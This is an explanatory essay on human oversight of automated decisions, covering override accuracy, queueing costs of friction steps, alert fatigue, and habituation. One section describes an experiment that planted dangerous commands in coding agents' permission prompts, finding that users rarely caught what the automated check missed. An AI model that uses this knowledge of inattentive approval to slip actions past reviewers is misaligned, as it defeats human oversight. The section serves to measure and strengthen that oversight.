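Harmful changes of mind can be rare. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), only 32 readings (0.6%) went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one after pathologists saw the AI's answer. Doctors can also fail to correct many of their own mistakes. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that individual doctors corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses with the AI's help.

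According to epocrates, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields suggests that pairing people with AI improves results when the people are better at the task than the AI, and worsens results when the AI is better. As AI gets stronger, more tasks fall into the second group.

AI is now much better than doctors at diagnosing written medical cases. OpenAI's o3, which is no longer a leading model, ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists scored 15.9% on a subset of them, according to Medical Economics. In October 2026, Microsoft announced a diagnostic system that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). An AI model also outperformed doctors on real emergency department records (Michigan Public, 2026, *In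 real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*).

These studies compared AI with doctors working without it, so they don't show how well doctors would overrule the newer systems. They do suggest that *e* has fallen a long way on this kind of task, and that a reviewer now has to be right more often to justify the delay. In the emergency department study, the AI also worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating. Similarly, a caseworker can read a letter that nobody entered into the model. When reviewers have information the AI lacks, their overrides should be right more often than on written cases, where both have the same facts.

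### The outcomes nobody sees

Nobody sees how a jailed defendant or a rejected job applicant would have done, just as a bank never sees whether the loan applicants it turns down would have repaid. The bail researchers had no outcomes for defendants whom judges jailed but the algorithm would have released. If they had relied only on the extreme assumptions that none of these defendants would have behaved well or that all would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

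The researchers narrowed this down using the court's rota. A defendant's judge depended largely on who was on shift, so judges working comparable shifts saw similar people. If a judge released nearly everyone with a low score, those defendants' behavior showed how the whole group behaved, including people whom stricter judges would have jailed. For each range of scores, the researchers measured misconduct under stricter and more lenient judges, then extended the trend to a judge who released everybody. The method depends on that trend continuing, but the results were similar when they calculated it in several ways.

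In an office without such a rota, the records can be badly misleading. Suppose caseworkers accept 100 red flags and override another 100, making 20 mistakes in each group. An audit of payments finds 16 of the 20 ineligible people they paid, but only five of the 20 honest claimants whose money they stopped win an appeal. The records then show 16 mistakes among the overrides and five among the acceptances. A manager could conclude that caseworkers should trust the model more, although they were equally accurate in both groups.

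Even a large set of records may not settle who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots flagged by an AI tool in the first year after the hospitals introduced it, but only 12% by the second year. The drop is consistent with radiologists learning that the tool was usually right, but also with them no longer checking.

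Only 3.8% of the patients had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the treatment may have worked. Patients who come back for a second scan are also unlikely to be typical.

A benefits office could get better evidence than this by picking claims at random from both the accepted and the overridden flags, continuing to pay them, and investigating each one fully. The sample would have to be random because claims that look suspicious or lead to complaints are not typical. A court could not release defendants at random without putting people in danger.

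### Which outcome to measure

A reviewer can also look wrong because the researchers measured something other than the reviewer's goal. By law, the judges in the bail study could consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the comparison with the algorithm unusually fair. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crime. But an arrest depends partly on where the police patrol, and none of these measures includes the job or home that someone may lose by spending a month in jail.

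In child protection, the algorithm predicted whether a child would enter foster care, while the workers had to decide whether a visit would help. About 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, and another visit might have added little. A team could therefore have agreed with such a child's score and still decided against a visit. So Grimon and Mills judged the teams by hospital records, which were available for every child, investigated or not.

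The benefits office would face the same difficulty with the claimant who was in hospital when the payslips were due. If the payslips later show that the claimant earned slightly too much in April, an audit would record the caseworker's decision to keep paying as a wrongful override, even though the caseworker may have had good reason to wait for the payslips before stopping the rent payments.

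## What friction costs in time and attention

Even a friction step that makes caseworkers' overrides more accurate delays other claimants, and in a busy office the delay can be much longer than the step. Suppose one caseworker receives eight claims an hour on average, at random times, and spends an average of six minutes on each. A claim takes half an hour on average from arrival to decision. If a friction step adds one minute per claim, that average rises to an hour and 45 minutes.

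### How one minute becomes more than an hour

These figures come from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Let *λ* be the number of claims that arrive per hour, and *μ* the number the caseworker could decide per hour if always busy. Then:

average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

At six minutes a claim, *μ* is 10, and 1 / (10 − 8) is half an hour. At seven minutes, *μ* is about 8.57, and 1 / 0.57 is 1.75 hours. The extra minute slows the caseworker by only 14%, but it uses up 71% of the spare capacity. The caseworker needs that capacity because a queue forms when several claims arrive at once, and it shrinks only during quiet spells.

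| Minutes per claim | Share of time the caseworker is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 9 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 67% | 15 minutes | 2 |
| 6 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 7 | 93% | 1 hour 45 minutes | 14 |
| 7.25 | 97% | 3 hours 38 minutes | 29 |

At seven and a half minutes per decision, claims arrive as fast as the caseworker can decide them, and the backlog grows without limit. In an office with staff to spare, the same extra minute does little harm, since going from four minutes to five adds only about six minutes to the average.

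The formula assumes that claims arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the caseworker takes them in order, and that nobody gives up. It also assumes that the time per claim varies a lot, with many quick claims and a few very long ones. If every claim took the same time, the averages would be 18 minutes at six minutes a claim and 56 at seven, so the extra minute would still triple the wait.

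These are also long-run averages. At seven minutes a claim, the queue takes roughly a hundred working hours to approach its full length, so an office that tested a friction step for a week would not see most of the delay.

The office could bring the average back to half an hour with about a sixth more staff time. It could also let caseworkers share a queue, so that one can take the next claim while another is stuck on a long one. If two caseworkers share 16 claims an hour, at seven minutes each, the average time to a decision is 54 minutes, including the wait. Selective friction would help too. Adding the minute to only one claim in five raises the average from the original half-hour to about 36 minutes.

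### What waiting does to people

Long waits can harm people even when the decision goes their way. Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2017) studied applicants for US disability insurance in *Does Delay Cause Decay?* Offices assigned similar applicants to examiners more or less at random. The average examiner took about three months to reach a first decision, and the slowest tenth took almost two months longer than the fastest tenth. Slow examiners approved about as many people as fast ones, so the researchers could separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the decision.

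Among people approved at the first decision, each extra month of waiting reduced later employment by 0.39 percentage points, or about 4%, and annual earnings by $126. The effect on employment lasted at least six years after the application. Many other applicants appealed, so the average wait for a final decision was 13.5 months. The researchers estimate that this wait reduced employment among all applicants by 4.2 percentage points in the short run and 1.6 points in the long run.

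Part of this harm is specific to disability insurance, because applicants have strong reasons to limit their work while they wait. A housing claimant can keep working, and delay is more likely to harm them through debt or rent arrears. These delays also lasted months, so a one-minute step would cause comparable harm only if it created a serious backlog. The study doesn't show whether slow examiners made better decisions, since two examiners can approve the same number of people but choose different ones.

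Delay had no detectable effect on people who got their answer within five months of becoming disabled. The programme pays nobody during those five months, so a faster decision would not have brought them money any sooner. A benefits office could likewise add its checks while a claim is already waiting for something else, such as a landlord's reply.

### A drug alert that worked too well

A hard stop prevents someone from completing an action. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a slightly weaker version in a trial published in 2010, with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The trial concerned the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications.

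According to Penn Medicine, the "nearly hard stop" blocked orders combining the two drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Clinicians in the control group received the hospitals' usual pharmacist intervention. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the hard-stop alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

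The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, but none of the patients came to harm. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

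Four of the 194 hard-stop alerts, or about one in 50, led to a known delay. Judging by the control group's rate, the hard stop prevented about 85 orders. The trial mainly measured what clinicians ordered, so we can't tell from it how many bleeds this prevented or whether the four delays were justified.

A hard stop is safest when the rule behind it has almost no exceptions. But about 300 patients a year at two of Penn's hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, sometimes for good reason. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber. If the benefits office blocked every payment until payslips arrived, it would catch some ineligible claims but also cut off the claimant who was in hospital. The office would at least need someone who could lift the block the same day.

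### Doctors who say they lack the time

Reviewers may resist friction even when they think it would improve their decisions. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, interviewed and observed eye doctors at a Danish hospital who screen diabetes patients for retinal damage. An AI tool marks each image green, yellow or red according to how many signs of damage it finds. When all of a patient's images were green, the doctors spent about five seconds on each instead of 15, which saves about 100 seconds on a set of ten. But the tool looks for only two kinds of damage, and one doctor recalled that it had labelled an image green despite a large tumour.

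The researchers built a prototype to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. It hid the AI's findings until the doctor had entered a diagnosis, then prompted the doctor for a written reason if the doctor had found something, and showed the AI's finding if the doctor had missed it. Of the six doctors who evaluated it, three expected it to improve accuracy but slow them down. The other three didn't think their diagnoses could get much more accurate. One doctor said "Efficiency is king today," but thought the prototype would be the best way to work if time were unlimited.

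These are opinions about a prototype, and the doctors may have overestimated how much time the friction would add. Bach and colleagues cite an experiment in which 19 radiologists either saw the AI's assessment immediately or recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often but took no longer overall. Deciding first probably adds more time when the AI's answer would have let a doctor skip most of the work, as the green labels did.

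### Habituation

Time is easier to measure than attention, which can fade while the friction step still takes just as long. Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often they encounter it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain forms a model of a warning the first time someone sees it. When a later warning seems to match, the person relies on the model and looks at the new warning less closely, even without deciding to ignore it.

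In the first of two experiments, the researchers scanned participants' brains and tracked their eyes as they viewed warnings over five days. Attention fell within each day and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week.

In the second experiment, 102 students spent three weeks installing and ranking phone apps from what they believed was an ordinary app store. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. Students who always saw the same style of warning rejected 87% of these apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rejection rate fell only to 76%.

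The students' attention faded even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day, more than a third of the warnings listed a dangerous permission, and they believed their own phones were at risk. Each student saw about 70 warnings over the three weeks. A caseworker who gets a prompt on each of forty claims a day would see that many in less than two days. But the students only had to recognise a forbidden phrase, whereas a caseworker may have to answer a question about income data. A new colour can make the caseworker look at that question again, but it doesn't help them answer it.

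### Alert fatigue in medicine

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that hospital software gives them about dangerous drug combinations, allergies and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96%. At one Saudi hospital, doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

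People often blame overrides on alert fatigue, which Ray and Wilson (2026) define as dismissing alerts because there are too many or because they are irrelevant, though they say the criteria for recognising it are poorly defined. A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, since many alerts deserve to be overridden. In the Saudi hospital, doctors' two most common reasons for overriding an alert were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, as recommended. Those doctors may have taken the warning seriously, or just picked a convenient reason.

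Ancker and colleagues used three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians in and around New York to test two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is that clinicians get used to an alert over time, and the other is that they receive too many uninformative alerts. Acceptance of six new reminders did not fall after their introduction, which is evidence against the first explanation. Consistent with the second, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept a given one. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient.

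The study was observational, so busier or more complicated visits could explain part of this. Still, it suggests that a prompt can remain effective if it usually gives new information. The justification prompt for antibiotics, which still worked after 18 months, appeared only when a prescription looked questionable. But Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

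### Approving what an AI agent does

Coding agents provide newer evidence from a different kind of task. They write software and run commands on a user's computer, and they often ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

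Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so it is hard to tell from that figure alone whether users are paying attention. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and once per session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the model Anthropic uses to screen commands blocked 89% of them.

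| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a human second reviewer who has stopped reading adds almost no protection.

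About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. The testers also had no code of their own at stake. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many safe ones the check or the testers would have blocked.

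The comparison applies only partly to casework. A dangerous command can often be recognised from its text, but a wrong red flag may look exactly like a right one until someone opens the file. The benefits office also has no automated check that can identify 89% of its model's mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that a required click can achieve little when people see the same request all day.

Users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and about half of the active users of the command-line version have created rules that let some commands run without asking. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Plans may contain more to object to than single commands do, but people may also pay more attention to an occasional question about the whole task than to frequent questions about its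 parts.

### When the backlog and the habit grow together

Reviewers can pay less attention even as the wait for review grows. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments. Meanwhile, the median time between an agent submitting its code and a person reviewing it grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours.

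Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably building up a backlog and spending less effort on each review. Better code could also explain the rise in approvals, because the agents received updates during those months and the study did not measure quality directly. Whatever the cause, the longer wait before a review did not show that reviewers were reading more carefully. A manager who looked only at how long claims took could likewise mistake slowness for thoroughness.

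### Fewer and more varied prompts

The most direct remedy is to show fewer prompts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the override rate fell after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts, but the rate can fall without doctors paying more attention. Suppose doctors override 90 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. Doctors then override 40 of the remaining 50, so the rate drops from 90% to 80% even though they respond to those alerts exactly as before. To show that fewer prompts help, the hospital would have to compare how doctors respond to the alerts it kept before and after the change. A review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that doctors override.

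Other ways to reduce alert fatigue include ranking alerts by severity and using software that learns which ones to suppress. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of the evidence, reports that these have proved feasible in single-site studies. But if caseworkers approve flags out of habit, software that learns from their responses could treat those approvals as evidence that the prompts are unnecessary and remove the ones caseworkers most need.

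Timing may also matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. A question about the age of the income data would probably work better beside the flag than on the caseworker's login screen.

Varying the prompts has the best direct support, from the three-week experiment with phone apps. A benefits office could vary the question as well as the colours, asking about the income data on one claim and about missing letters on another. That might keep caseworkers thinking about the prompts as well as noticing them, but the experiment tested only changes in appearance. Bach and colleagues suggest using steps against anchoring only periodically, which would also save time, though they did not test this either.

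### Seeded test cases

An office can also check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by adding test cases with known answers to the queue. For example, it could take an old claim that the model wrongly flagged, change the name and dates, and see whether the caseworker dismisses the flag. The office would have to keep decisions on test claims from reaching real people. It should also include some correct flags, because caseworkers who expect every test flag to be wrong may start rejecting good advice.

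Mitchell and colleagues propose that missed test cases trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but they did not test whether this works. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted cases can reveal inattention, but the testers received no feedback that might have improved their attention. The closest support for the proposal is Cymek's finding that expecting such feedback made people working in pairs more thorough.

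A small number of test cases gives little information about any one person. A caseworker who catches half of all wrong flags could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70% on a test with 20 of them. An office can get a more reliable figure by combining everyone's results, which would also make the tests less threatening. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may try to improve their scores instead of their decisions.

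Test cases also take time. Adding one for every 20 real claims would raise a caseworker's load from 8 claims an hour to 8.4. If each claim takes six minutes, the average time to a decision would rise from 30 minutes to about 38. If each takes seven, it would rise from an hour and three-quarters to almost six hours. An office close to its limit would need extra staff before it could use test cases to measure how attentive its caseworkers are.

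Some warning signs take less effort to collect because the office already has the records. It could check whether caseworkers are spending less time on each claim while approving the same share, or whether they spend no longer on complicated claims than on simple ones. Neither sign proves inattention, since people also get faster with practice, but the office could use either to decide when a round of test cases would be worthwhile.

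### Workload limits

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks, and Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too much AI-written code. Neither paper tested these measures. Vance and colleagues found partial recovery overnight, which gives some reason to expect rest to help but also suggests that one night is not enough to undo a week of repetition.

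The medical evidence on workload is mixed. The review of decision support and nursing vigilance describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. Ancker and colleagues found no link between how many patients clinicians saw and how often they accepted alerts. But the study counted patients and visits over a whole year, which would miss the difference between a steady day and six hours without a break.

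A limit on how many claims each caseworker reviews also reduces the office's capacity unless it hires someone to review the rest. If eight claims arrive each hour and each takes six minutes to review, a 15-minute break every two hours would lower the caseworker's average capacity from 10 claims an hour to 8.75. Treating the breaks as a slower average pace, the formula gives a time to decision of 80 minutes instead of 30. The caseworker might be more alert after each break, but someone else would still have to cover the queue during it.
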